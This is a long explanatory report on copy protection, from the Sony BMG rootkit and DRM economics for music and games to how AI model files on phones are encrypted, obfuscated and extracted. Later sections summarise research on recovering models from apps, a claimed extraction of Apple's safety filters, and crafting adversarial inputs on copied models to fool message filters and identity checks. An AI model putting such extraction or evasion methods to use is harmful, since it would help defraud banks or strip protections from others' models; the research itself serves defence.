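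Felten had faced a similar threat from the recording industry over an earlier paper, and both men were cautious when they studied Sony BMG's discs in 2005. Their lawyers, Mulligan and Perzanowski, wrote that before the rootkit became public, the two researchers had to divide their time between research and long discussions of their legal position. In the lawyers' view, the resulting delay "left millions at risk for weeks longer than necessary".

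The lawyers thought the researchers would probably have won in court. One American appeals court had ruled that the law does not protect a measure that blocks one route to a work and leaves another open. Any CD player could play the songs on these discs, so the weakness of the protection would have helped the researchers' case. But a successful defence is still expensive, and the law's exception for security testing was too unclear to rely on. The US Copyright Office later granted a temporary exemption for research on CD protection with security flaws.

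Mulligan and Perzanowski knew the facts first-hand, but they were also arguing for a change in the law. Fear of legal consequences was one cause of delay, but not the only one. F-Secure had its own report on the rootkit ready in October 2005 and was holding it until First4Internet finished an uninstaller, as security companies usually do.

### From blog post to recall

F-Secure had learned of the rootkit from Guarino, who found it on his own computer on 30 September 2005 and emailed the company his records. F-Secure warned Sony BMG on 4 October, according to Mulligan and Perzanowski, or on 17 October, according to MIT Technology Review. F-Secure's head of research thought the only solution was to stop selling the discs. He said First4Internet instead planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and leave the discs already sold as they were.

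Russinovich knew nothing about this when he tested a rootkit detector he had co-written. The detector compares the files Windows lists with those on the disk, and it found unlisted files on his own computer. He traced them to a country album by Van Zant and published his findings on 31 October.

The first Trojan appeared within two weeks. Sony BMG suspended production of XCP discs on 11 November, and on 14 November it said it would exchange the discs customers had bought. It also recalled those still in shops. About 2.6 million of the 4.7 million XCP discs had not yet been sold.

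The recall went slowly. Around the end of November, Russinovich reported that shops in several American cities still had the discs on their shelves and many shop assistants had never heard of a recall. Sony BMG stopped making MediaMax discs in December but never formally recalled them.

### Sony BMG's defence, and why it failed

Sony BMG at first played down the problem. Thomas Hesse, who ran its digital business, told National Public Radio on 4 November that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is", and asked why they should care. The company later said it had wanted a consumer-friendly product and had never intended to cause security problems.

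Cary Sherman, president of the Recording Industry Association of America, made a stronger case, saying that Sony BMG had not known of the vulnerability, that plenty of other software had created similar problems, and that few companies had responded by withdrawing their products. Russinovich replied that hiding software and reporting on customers without telling them were not ordinary vulnerabilities.

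Halderman and Felten gave three reasons why customers were so much angrier than they usually are about faulty software:

- Many buyers did not expect a music CD to contain software at all. People accept that an email program may have bugs because they need the program, but a CD does not need one.
- The companies had chosen some of the harmful features deliberately, including the rootkit, the installation without consent and the reports on listening.
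- Where the companies had made real mistakes, their aggressive methods made the consequences worse. A user who corrected MediaMax's file permissions, for example, would find that the next protected disc had undone the correction.

Someone who downloads a free game may accept some risk in return, but Sony BMG's customers had paid the normal price for a CD that did less than an ordinary one and exposed them to more risk. Mulligan and Perzanowski thought this added to the anger. The US government also objected. Stewart Baker, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, reminded copyright owners that "it's your intellectual property" but "it's not your computer".

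### The settlements

Texas sued Sony BMG under its new anti-spyware law on 21 November 2005, and customers filed class actions in several states. Sony BMG reached a preliminary settlement in the main class actions that December. It settled with California a year later and with 40 other states two days after that, as described in the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case* (2006). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, brought the last major case and announced the settlement terms in January 2007 in *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*.

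| Settlement | Money | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Class actions, December 2005 | $7.50 for each XCP disc | A replacement disc and free music downloads |
| California, 19 December 2006 | $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs; refunds of up to $175 for repairs | Notice before sale; consent before a disc connects to the internet |
| New Jersey and 39 other states, 21 December 2006 | $4.25 million; refunds of up to $175 for repairs | No further use of XCP or MediaMax |
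| FTC, 30 January 2007 | Up to $150 for repairs | Consent before installation; no hidden software; a working uninstaller |

Sony BMG denied liability in the class actions, and its agreement with the FTC was not an admission that it had broken the law.

The FTC's case was narrower than the public's complaints. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Sony BMG test all its software for security problems before release. In a letter of 28 June 2007 that made the order final, the FTC (2007) agreed that testing was good practice but declined to require it. The FTC's complaint had listed as unfair the installation of software without proper notice and consent, and the hiding of that software so that customers could not easily remove it, but not the failure to test. The order also barred Sony BMG from using the listening data it had collected for marketing,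 and required it to destroy such data within three days.

### What it cost

The recall cost Sony BMG about $6.5 million in return fees and manufacturing, according to Mulligan and Perzanowski. The company also paid the states $5.75 million, including $750,000 to Texas, bringing the total to about $12 million. If every buyer of an XCP disc had claimed the $7.50, the payments would have added nearly $16 million, but a settlement like this seldom reaches every customer. Sony BMG also paid refunds for repairs and its own legal bills.

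Felten and Halderman wrote in early 2006 that legal expenses and the recall "must have cost tens of millions of dollars". Their estimate is plausible, but they gave no breakdown and made it before the state settlements.

Customers had costs too, such as paying someone like Guarino to repair a computer. California estimated that 450,000 of its residents had bought discs covered by its refunds, but did not know how many had suffered damage. Musicians lost sales while their albums were off the shelves. My Morning Jacket, whose album had MediaMax, burned more than a hundred unprotected copies and sent them to unhappy fans.

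The damage to trust is much harder to establish. Felten and Halderman gave no figure for it. Mulligan and Perzanowski pointed to the Van Zant album, which ranked 887th among music sales on Amazon two days after Russinovich's post, 1,392nd the next day and 25,802nd by late November. The first drop followed customer warnings on the site, but the recall was under way by late November, so the disc may have been hard to buy by then. Sales in ordinary shops, where customers saw no such warnings, hardly changed. This suggests that informed buyers avoided the disc, but it is weak evidence of whether the public trusted record companies less.

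There is better evidence that the industry itself lost confidence in copy-protecting CDs. The head of Macrovision, a leading maker of copy protection, said the discovery of the rootkit had "spooked the industry", and his company stopped developing its CD system. By the end of 2006 no major label was releasing copy-protected discs. But the rootkit was not the only reason. When EMI dropped its copy protection that year, the trade magazine Billboard reported concerns that the protection was not slowing piracy.

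## Does protection that is easy to break ever pay?

The major labels had stopped copy-protecting CDs by the end of 2006, but they still required DRM on most of the songs they sold as downloads. Publishers of PC games pay for protection even now, knowing that somebody will probably break it. Protection makes money if it saves more sales than it drives away, and it might do that even if it is broken after two months.

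### The case for a weak lock

Halderman and Felten explain the record labels' reasoning with two imaginary music fans. If Alice cannot copy a CD for Bob, he might buy one himself. The copy protection only has to stop Alice, who, like most customers, is not a hacker. She has ordinary software and little patience. The discs Halderman tested in 2002 would have stopped her, since every popular Windows copying program failed on them.

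Inconvenience matters even when a free copy exists elsewhere. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues, the Microsoft engineers who doubted that DRM could stop popular material from spreading, conceded that only people who were very determined or very sensitive to price would download a pirated film they could rent for a few dollars. They also expected companies to police their own networks and mostly obey the law.

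A lock that is eventually broken can also pay if it holds for the first few weeks, because many products earn most of their money soon after release. According to McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, publishers pay for Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, by subscription, and many quietly remove it after a couple of months of sales. McNally recalls that for a long time nothing else could keep a big new game from reaching pirate sites within minutes of release.

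Copy protection can earn a label money even if it stops no piracy. Halderman and Felten pointed out that a label able to control whether a buyer moves songs from a CD to an iPod could charge extra for allowing it. The CD would then be worth less to the buyer, so the label would have to weigh the new fees against lost CD sales.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and his three co-authors used "darknet" for all the networks and tools people use to share digital content, including CDs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) They argued that somebody will get a copyable version of any popular item, and that fast connections will then carry it to everyone who wants it. Strong protection is not enough to prevent this, because an expert may break it, or somebody may leak the item before the company protects it.

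Whether easily broken protection is worthwhile depends on how fast copies spread, and by 2002 they spread much faster than before. Until the mid-1990s, friends exchanged tapes and floppy disks. A copy could take days or weeks to arrive, and nobody could search for one. Large collections of music then appeared on web servers, and in 1999 the file-sharing service Napster let people search one another's computers. Lawyers shut down the servers and, in effect, Napster, because it relied on a central index that they could target. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and those users could be sued too.

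The engineers therefore concluded that DRM's effectiveness depends on how copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. But if people shared only within isolated circles, even a system with a "break once, break everywhere" flaw would be highly effective, because a copy made in one circle would never reach another. Real networks fall in between, so they called for measurements of how quickly files spread through them.

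"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" still predicted that unauthorized file sharing, which it called the darknet, would prevail. A student shares files with people in the same dormitory, family and old school friends, so social circles overlap, and a few enthusiasts can carry a popular song from one group to another. Very few people would need to share files to supply the top 20 songs or films.

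By 2006, Halderman and Felten had concluded that stopping internet sharing was "not feasible" for any CD protection, because every commercially valuable song appeared on file-sharing networks as soon as it was released, if not sooner. The remaining realistic goal was to slow down buyers who wanted to copy a CD for someone else. But this brings in a sale only if the person who fails to get a copy from the buyer doesn't look for one online.

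Biddle and colleagues also concluded that a music shop would probably earn more if it sold unprotected files and competed with the darknet on convenience and price, because a song with DRM is less useful than the pirated version. They noted that programs that needed a dongle, a piece of hardware that serves as a key, had lost sales to unprotected rivals. They gave no sales figures for music, and no comparison was possible in 2002 because the major labels had not yet sold their catalogues as unprotected downloads.

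### What happened when EMI unlocked its downloads

EMI dropped DRM from its whole catalogue of downloads in April 2007, but Sony, Universal and Warner did not drop it completely until April 2009. This allows a comparison, because for two years one major label sold unlocked songs while the other three mostly sold locked ones.

Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap to measure the effect of DRM on American sales. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists, drawn at random from the four companies' rosters to include obscure records as well as hits. Zhang compared the change in EMI's digital sales with the change at the other labels over the same months. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all four labels equally, such as the growth of online shopping.

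Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 8% to 13%, and EMI's former head of digital operations told Zhang that the company had seen a rise of about 10%. The later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports the same figure.

The gain from removing DRM went to the albums that sold least. Sales rose 30% for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, and 24% for those under 100,000. Zhang found no clear effect for albums that had sold more than a million, but the estimate was very imprecise, ranging from a fall of about 32% to a rise of about 23%. DRM may therefore have somewhat protected sales of the hits, or it may have hurt them.

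Zhang's explanation is that people discover obscure music through friends, and DRM made this harder. A simpler explanation would be that an unlocked song is worth more to the buyer. To test between them, Zhang looked at EMI artists who had also recorded for other labels, such as Al Green. Their albums on the other labels had not become any more useful, yet sales of the less popular ones also rose, though less than those of the EMI albums. This is fairly good evidence for discovery. It also weakens the labels' case for protecting CDs, because the one kind of copying that Halderman and Felten thought a CD lock could slow down was copying between friends, which may help sales.

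The study's main weakness is that only one label changed its policy, so anything else that happened to EMI in those two years could be mistaken for an effect of DRM. Zhang's comparison of hits and obscure albums within EMI's own catalogue reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhang also calculated the margins of error as though albums varied independently, although EMI had made a single decision for all of them, so the results are probably less certain than they look. The other labels were also an imperfect comparison group because they began selling part of their catalogues without DRM on Amazon in autumn 2007, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

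The age of the albums most limits what the study can show about whether delay pays. All of them came out between 1975 and 2006, before EMI dropped DRM, so the study provides no evidence about the first weeks of a new release, when a lock should be worth most.

### What an early crack costs a game

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied those first weeks in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. His sample, as described in KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, was 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers cracked some of these games within days, releasing versions that run without the protection, and cracked others much later or not at all. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, Volckmann treats this timing as largely random, which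 lets him compare cracked games with similar games whose protection was still intact.

The loss depended heavily on the date of the crack. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these estimates:

| When hackers cracked the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero |

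For a game that would earn $50 million if never cracked, a crack in the release week would cost the publisher $10 million, and one six weeks later would cost $2.5 million. If an unprotected game does as badly as one cracked in its release week, six weeks of protection is worth $7.5 million before Denuvo's fee. Another six weeks would add at most $2.5 million, and after that almost no revenue would be left to protect. Volckmann saw "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

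Press accounts differ on the average loss. Heise's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average of 19%. Whichever figure is right, early cracks cost far more than late ones.

A more serious weakness is that Volckmann had no sales data and estimated revenue from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. The comparison would also mislead if hackers targeted the most wanted games first. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games they cracked faster, which is reassuring, but advance publicity might still have affected this.

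The study also cannot show how many people refused to buy a game because of Denuvo, since all 86 games had it. The 20% is the most that protection could save, and a publisher would have to subtract the sales lost to any customers it put off. Zhang's 10%, by contrast, is a net figure that already includes both the sales lost to piracy and the sales gained from happier customers. No one seems to have published a replication of Volckmann's estimates.

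### Denuvo since the end of 2025

Denuvo no longer reliably protects games in those first weeks. At the end of 2025, hackers developed a general way to bypass it. HotHardware's *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* relays reports that every single-player game Denuvo had protected, except virtual-reality titles, can now be cracked or bypassed, some within hours of release.

McNally explains that using the bypass meant switching off security features on one's own computer and then running a stranger's software, which some players refused to do. Publishers may therefore lose fewer sales to such a bypass than to an ordinary crack released on the same day. But ordinary cracks followed. In September 2026 Denuvo sued an anonymous hacker called voices38, accusing them of defeating its protection on at least 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026).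 The company does not own the games, so it relied on American anti-circumvention law rather than ordinary copyright. Voices38 replied online that "everything will continue as normal". Suing one prolific supplier makes sense if, as on Gnutella, a few people supply nearly everyone.

Because Volckmann's figures come from a period when Denuvo often went uncracked for weeks, they show what a few weeks of real protection would be worth rather than what a publisher gets for its money now.

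### When delay is worth paying for

The music and game results differ because Denuvo could delay unauthorized copying and EMI's download DRM could not. The songs EMI sold as protected downloads were also on sale on unprotected CDs, which anyone could copy and put online. A new game with Denuvo usually had no unprotected version until somebody cracked it.

Games are also easier to protect than songs. Biddle and colleagues explained that a program only has to resist alteration, for instance by checking that it is running on a licensed machine, whereas a protected song also needs a hidden key. Anyone who can hear a song can also copy it by recording it as it plays, which doesn't work for a game.

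A rough formula covers both cases. Suppose that a free copy, once available, takes away a fraction *d* of the revenue still to come. Suppose that the product earns a share *s* of its total revenue before that copy appears, and that the lock costs a fraction *c* of revenue, through fees and customers it drives away. Compared with selling the product unprotected, the lock then gains roughly

*d* × *s* − *c*

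as a fraction of total revenue. Volckmann's estimates imply that *d* is about 20% and that a game earns about 75% of its revenue in six weeks, since a crack at that point costs only a quarter as much as one in the release week. Six weeks of protection is therefore worth about 15% of revenue, minus *c*. For EMI's downloads *s* was close to zero, which leaves only the cost. If removing DRM raised sales by 10%, the DRM had been costing about 9% of what EMI could have sold.

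If Denuvo put off customers at the same rate, six weeks of protection would still leave a gain of about 6%. Protection that failed after a quarter of the revenue had come in would leave a loss of about 4%. The 9% comes from old albums and may be quite wrong for games, but the result depends heavily on the revenue lost from customers who are put off, which Volckmann's comparison cannot measure.

Delay has value, then, under three conditions.

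**Protection that is easy to break can be worthwhile if it lasts while the product is most valuable.** Two months is long enough for many games, but a product that keeps its value for years needs protection that lasts for years. The publisher of *007 First Light* removed Denuvo from the Steam version two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). Volckmann's figures suggest that Denuvo stops being useful at about that point.

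If an unprotected copy is freely available, easily broken protection is pointless from the first day, and a freely available close substitute can make it nearly pointless. For a model file, the substitute might be an open-weight model (one whose files the developer lets anyone download) with similar abilities.

**Easily broken protection is more likely to be worthwhile if it does little harm to honest users.** Players have long complained that Denuvo slows games down, and McNally notes that research on this reaches opposite conclusions depending on who produced it. The harm from Sony BMG's discs is clearer. People who bought an XCP disc could end up with a rootkit, while people who downloaded the same songs illegally got ordinary music files.

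## How are AI model files on phones and computers protected, and how well has it worked?

Many phone apps run an AI model on the phone itself, for example to recognise a face or read the number on a bank card. Some developers leave the model file unprotected. Others use software protections, which usually do little more to honest users than take up some memory and make the app slower to start. These protections therefore do far less harm than Sony BMG's discs did, but it is harder to establish how long they keep anyone out.

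### What each protection hides

Developers have four main kinds of software protection to choose from, and they can combine them.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What must stay exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody | The whole file |
| Unusual file format | What the file is and how its contents are arranged | Someone searching the app for standard model files | The software that reads the format, which comes with the app |
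| Encryption, with decryption when the app runs | The stored weights | Someone who has the file but cannot inspect the running app | The decrypted weights, in the device's memory |
| Obfuscation | The model's structure and true weights | Someone trying to understand or alter the model | Calculations that give the same answers as the original |
| Tying the model to one app | Values the model needs to give correct answers | Someone who moves the file into another app | The app's own check and the key it produces |

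An unusual format is the weakest of the four, and developers don't always choose it for protection. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found 24 whose model files followed no clear naming convention, which may just have been untidy naming.

Encryption stops a competitor who downloads an app and looks through its files. It does much less against a phone's owner, who is in the same position as the buyer of a DVD. Phones restrict what their owners can inspect, but owners can often remove those restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking.

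### The first large count

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that contained AI models. They treated a model file as protected only if its contents looked like random data, as encrypted files do. 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, had no protection by this test. Anyone could get those models by downloading and unpacking the apps.

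On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. This gap may be due more to suppliers than to app developers. Many Chinese developers bought their models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition. Encryption was available for SenseTime's software, and about 79% of the apps that used it had protected models, against around 20% of those that used Google's TensorFlow. Chinese developers may also have been more aware of the risk.

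The researchers then tested how well the encryption worked. They picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models, installed them on their own phones and allowed two hours for each. They used simple, widely available methods to imitate a knowledgeable attacker who was not especially skilled. They got the AI feature to run in 29 of the apps and recovered decrypted models from 18. Their paper gives the success rate as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%.

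The researchers failed with the other 53 apps, mostly for reasons that had little to do with security. Some would not install, and several Chinese loan and banking apps required a local phone number or bank account before the AI feature would start. The 62% therefore applies only to apps that the researchers could get working, and their failure with the rest does not show that those apps had better encryption.

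A few developers had added extra layers of protection. One lender's app encrypted its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle. Another app encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the description of the model's inputs, so that a thief would not know what to feed it. The extra layers slowed Sun and colleagues down, but they recovered what they needed in all three cases because each app had to undo every layer before it could use its model.

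Researchers told 12 major companies about the leaks, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for better hardware.

### How 18 models affected 347 apps

Many app developers buy their models from companies such as SenseTime or Megvii instead of training their own, and different customers often receive the same file. Only 22% of the protected models in the study were unique to one app. The most widely shared, a SenseTime model for liveness detection, appeared in 81 apps. Liveness detection checks that a real person, and not something like a photograph, is in front of the camera.

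Anyone who recovers a shared model from one app therefore has it from all the others. Sun and colleagues matched the encrypted files across their collection and found, without having to open the other apps, that the 18 models they had recovered affected 347 apps, about two in five of those with protected models. An app company can lose a model through another company's app, however careful it is with its own.

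The researchers favoured widely used models when they chose which Chinese apps to test, so 18 models chosen at random would probably have affected fewer than 347 apps. But a real thief would also start with the popular models.

There is some evidence that people wanted to use these models without paying. Megvii charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, which developers usually shipped inside the app with little protection. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies. They thought the use was probably illegal but did not confirm it. If so, some companies had found it easier to copy a licence than to extract the model.

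### Has encryption become harder to defeat?

The main evidence that protection has worked comes from *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried the same approach on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models. Some extracted models lacked the notes describing their inputs and outputs, so the researchers could not run them normally. Other apps used decryption routines that the researchers did not recognise, and what they captured was not a valid model.

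This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems. Sun and colleagues had also failed with 11 of the 29 apps they got working, or 38%. The newer paper gives the size of its pilot only as "several" apps, so the difference between 38% and nearly half could easily be chance. Missing notes are also a weak defence, since the thief already has the weights, and the researchers later developed a way to recover the notes. The unfamiliar decryption routines were a real obstacle, but they protect a model only while they stay unfamiliar, and Kerckhoffs advised against relying on that kind of secret.

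In larger studies since then, researchers have recovered models from most of the apps they tried. A tool called THEMIS adds a watermark to a model already inside an app, so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy from its answers. It has to extract the model before marking it, and it succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team reused the models of 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%. Both samples probably included many unprotected models, so neither figure shows how often encryption was defeated.

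The most recent survey of the field, by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describes stealing models from phones as "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption methods and unusual AI software. That seems right for the better-protected apps. For an ordinary app with standard encryption, the best available estimate of the delay is still from 2020, when stealing the model took less than an hour for a camera app and several hours for a difficult app. That is enough to stop a casual user but not a skilled hobbyist.

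### Disguising a model that still has to work

Obfuscation is meant to hide a model while it runs, when encryption no longer can. An early tool, ModelObfuscator, renamed the parts of a model, hid its weights and added layers meant only to confuse. According to the 2026 survey, this slowed the model by only about 1% but used about 20% more memory and added 3 to 60 megabytes to the app. The tool's developers later found that someone who watched the model run could still get past the obfuscation.

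Their next tool, DynaMO, splits the information between pairs of operations, so that neither operation is correct by itself. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose one step of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 0.5, so that together they multiply by 3. The tool picks a random number, say 7, multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The app now stores 42 and 1/14. Both are wrong, but 42 × 1/14 is still 3. Real models use large grids of numbers called matrices, but the same trick works. If *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the weights of two consecutive steps and *A* is a random matrix that has an inverse, then

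(*W*<sub>2</sub> *A*<sup>−1</sup>) × (*A* *W*<sub>1</sub>) = *W*<sub>2</sub> × *W*<sub>1</sub>.

In tests, DynaMO cut the share of weights that an attack could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, and it used 28.1% more memory. Half the weights probably won't work as a model by themselves, though they could give a thief a head start on training a replacement. The result applies only to the attacks the developers tried, and as with obfuscation in general, nobody can calculate how well DynaMO would resist a better one.

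Huang and colleagues trace the problem to a limit on every such tool. The disguised model has to compute the same function as the original, or the app would give its users wrong answers. Whatever the tool has hidden must therefore come back together while the model runs, on a machine that the attacker may control. In the example, an attacker learns nothing useful from seeing only 42, but can watch both steps and see that they multiply by 3.

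Sun and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can copy an obfuscated model and use it without understanding it, because it still gives the right answers. So obfuscation is better at protecting a model's design than at stopping someone from using the model for free.

Another tool, CustomDLCoder, converts the model file into ordinary program code, so a thief has no obvious file to look for. But the survey also describes a method for rebuilding models from compiled programs, so the conversion slows extraction without preventing it.

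### Tying a model to one app

App developers who worry mainly about rivals reusing their models can try to make the models useless in any other app. MMGuard, a tool for Android apps, alters a model so that it gives correct answers only if it receives a key. The app works out this key from information about its own digital signature. If someone moves the model into another app, the key is wrong and the predictions become worthless. The app also checks at startup whether the model has been changed, and stops if it has.

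According to the survey, MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of the 43 apps in its developers' test. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup, which a user would barely notice.

With MMGuard, a separate key for each app could make shared models safer, because a file copied from one lender's app would not run in another's. But the check, the key and the code that restores the weights are all on the phone, so someone who studies the app closely enough can find out how it produces the key, restore the weights and use them anywhere. MMGuard therefore hides a model much better from other apps than from the phone's owner.

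A watermark like the one THEMIS adds may help the owner prove a theft, but it does not prevent copying. It can also make the model less accurate, by up to 12.76% when the researchers did not have the model's list of labels. Huang and colleagues add that a thief can sometimes weaken the watermark by converting the model to another format or placing other software between the model and its users.

### Models that come with the device

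Phone and computer makers also build models into their operating systems and don't always encrypt them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and folders from Apple's software for phones, tablets, televisions and Macs, and found readable weights in 368 (32%). These are mostly small models for jobs such as filtering text messages or predicting when a battery will finish charging. The total counts copies of the same model on different devices separately.

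The researchers acknowledge that their test accepted a file even if all the numbers they sampled from it were the same, which might mean that they had sampled empty space. Only 43 of the 281 weight files counted as readable passed solely for this reason, but those 43 contained more than half of the data. So the finding that many weights are readable is solid, but the amount of readable data is uncertain.

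Apple may not see the readable weights as a failure. It keeps models that are part of the operating system on a sealed section of the device's storage, which the device checks when it starts. The seal prevents lasting changes to the files but does not hide them. Small models like these may also be of little use to anyone else. The researchers reported three other problems to Apple, including a crash, and Apple replied that none of them crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable weights.

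Some built-in models are meant for safety, which gives people a different reason to examine them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports that a model was recovered from SafetyCore, an Android component that checks images for sensitive content, and argues that encryption alone would not prevent such extraction. Apple's on-device language model has about 3 billion parameters, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes built-in guardrails meant to reduce harmful inputs and outputs. According to *7.7.25* (2025), an episode of the podcast Hacker News Highlights, a developer claimed in July 2025 to have extracted the safety filters from Apple's models, but no reliable report seems to have confirmed the claim.

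Language models are the biggest gap in the evidence. They cost far more to develop than a face detector, so their owners have more to lose. *TZ-LLM* (2025) warns that a language model on a jailbroken phone faces the same risk of leaking as any other model, but it relies on an earlier study for how often apps protect their models. Huang and colleagues found that research on phone models deals mostly with image recognition and hardly at all with language. Nobody seems to have published how many apps protect their language models or how often that protection fails.

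Some of these models hardly need protection. The survey mentions Google's Gemma 4 family, which includes two versions designed for phones. Gemma is an open-weight model, so an app developer has secret weights to protect only after training it further.

### Attacks on other people's devices

Having a copy of a model also makes it easier to fool the same model on somebody else's device. An attacker can test slightly altered inputs on the copy in private until one makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attacker can then use it against the target's phone even if the phone is secure, because the attack doesn't require breaking into it.

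*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against attackers with and without an identical copy of the model. Several defences gave partial protection when the attacker had no copy. When the attacker had one, all of them failed except training a different model for each device, which would be too expensive for most developers.

They proposed a version of the same idea that needs fewer resources, in which each user receives a copy with different weights and a different structure but nearly the same abilities. In their tests, this cut the success rate of attacks by 49% on average and by 81% at best, but many attacks still worked. Developers would have to change how they distribute apps, since they would need to prepare a separate copy of the model for each user.

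Developers currently tend to ship the same model on different devices. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 iPad AI models of one type were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone versions. They also altered 20 text messages to mislead one of Apple's message filters, and changed its verdict on 13. The results were the same on all three copies of the filter they tested, including one from an iPad.

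The same team showed that someone who can write to a model file can change what the model does. On a jailbroken test device, they changed 16 bytes of one model's weights and reversed its prediction for seven of eight inputs. This is a smaller threat to other people, because the attacker would need deep control of the victim's device. Restarting the device also restores the original file, unless the attacker controls the startup process too.

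Hiding the file would not stop every attack of this kind. Many models on phones are adapted from public ones, and the survey describes a study in which researchers fooled 38 of 53 apps using stand-ins built from those public models. Researchers have also paid more attention to theft than to deception. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences were against copying. About a third of the papers on attacks dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did.

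How much this matters depends on who controls the input. Huang and colleagues consider many of these attacks impractical because the phone's user normally decides what the camera sees, and an attacker cannot easily substitute an altered picture. This argument holds for apps that identify plants or sort holiday photographs, but not for identity checks, where the person holding the phone may be the attacker. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 apps, and more than 100 of the apps in their study used AI models for banking or loans. They did not try to defraud any of these apps, but a fraudster who had extracted one of the models could practise against it before applying for a loan in another person's name.

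## Can a secure chip hide a model from the person who owns the device?

Software protections on a phone fail because the decrypted model ends up in memory that the phone's owner can inspect. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent the owner from reading that memory. Many devices already have a TEE, such as Arm's TrustZone or Intel's SGX. TrustZone, which is common on phones, divides the processor into an ordinary side for apps and the operating system and a small secure side whose memory the ordinary side cannot read.

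### How the model gets in

Before releasing a key, the developer needs to know that it is going to a real TEE and not to a program imitating one. The check is called attestation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, describe how a model reaches a device this way, with SGX as their example:

1. The TEE produces a report on the code it is running and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The device sends the report to the developer's server.
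2. The server checks the report. If the chip is genuine and the code is the version the developer approved, the server authorises the TEE to receive the model.
3. The device downloads the encrypted model. Its owner can copy this file freely, but the copy is useless without the key.
4. The server sends the key over a connection secured during attestation. The operating system passes the messages along but cannot read them.
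5. The TEE decrypts the weights in its own memory.

A secure chip improves on DVD copy protection because the developer checks each chip before releasing the key to it and can refuse a chip with a known flaw.

The developer still has to trust that the manufacturer built the isolation correctly and kept the signing keys safe. The small operating system inside the TEE and the program that runs the model must also be sound, because a bug in either could leak the weights. *TZ-LLM*, a system for running language models inside TrustZone, trusts all of these along with the phone's AI accelerator. It does not try to defend against physical attacks on the phone's memory, because TrustZone does not require that memory to be encrypted, or against side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing or power use.

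Even a perfect TEE would not prevent distillation, since the device's owner can still ask the model questions and train another model on the answers. Mao and colleagues aim only to ensure that an attacker learns nothing beyond what those answers reveal.

### Running the whole model inside

The simplest plan is to put all the weights in the TEE and do every calculation there. But phone makers designed TEEs for small jobs, and running a language model takes a lot of memory. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, takes up about 8 GB even when compressed, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps.

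Reserving memory only when someone uses the model causes a delay. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, so the phone must first move other data out of the way. *TZ-LLM* reports a total delay of 11.6 seconds on a test board. Moving the data took up to 4.2 seconds, setting up the software took 2.3, and decryption took 0.9. Reading the file from storage took most of the rest.

The other difficulty is speed. Phones do much of their AI work on an accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU), which normally belongs to the ordinary side. Without the NPU, the board's main processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt before it could start writing the answer. The NPU did this step 12.5 times faster.

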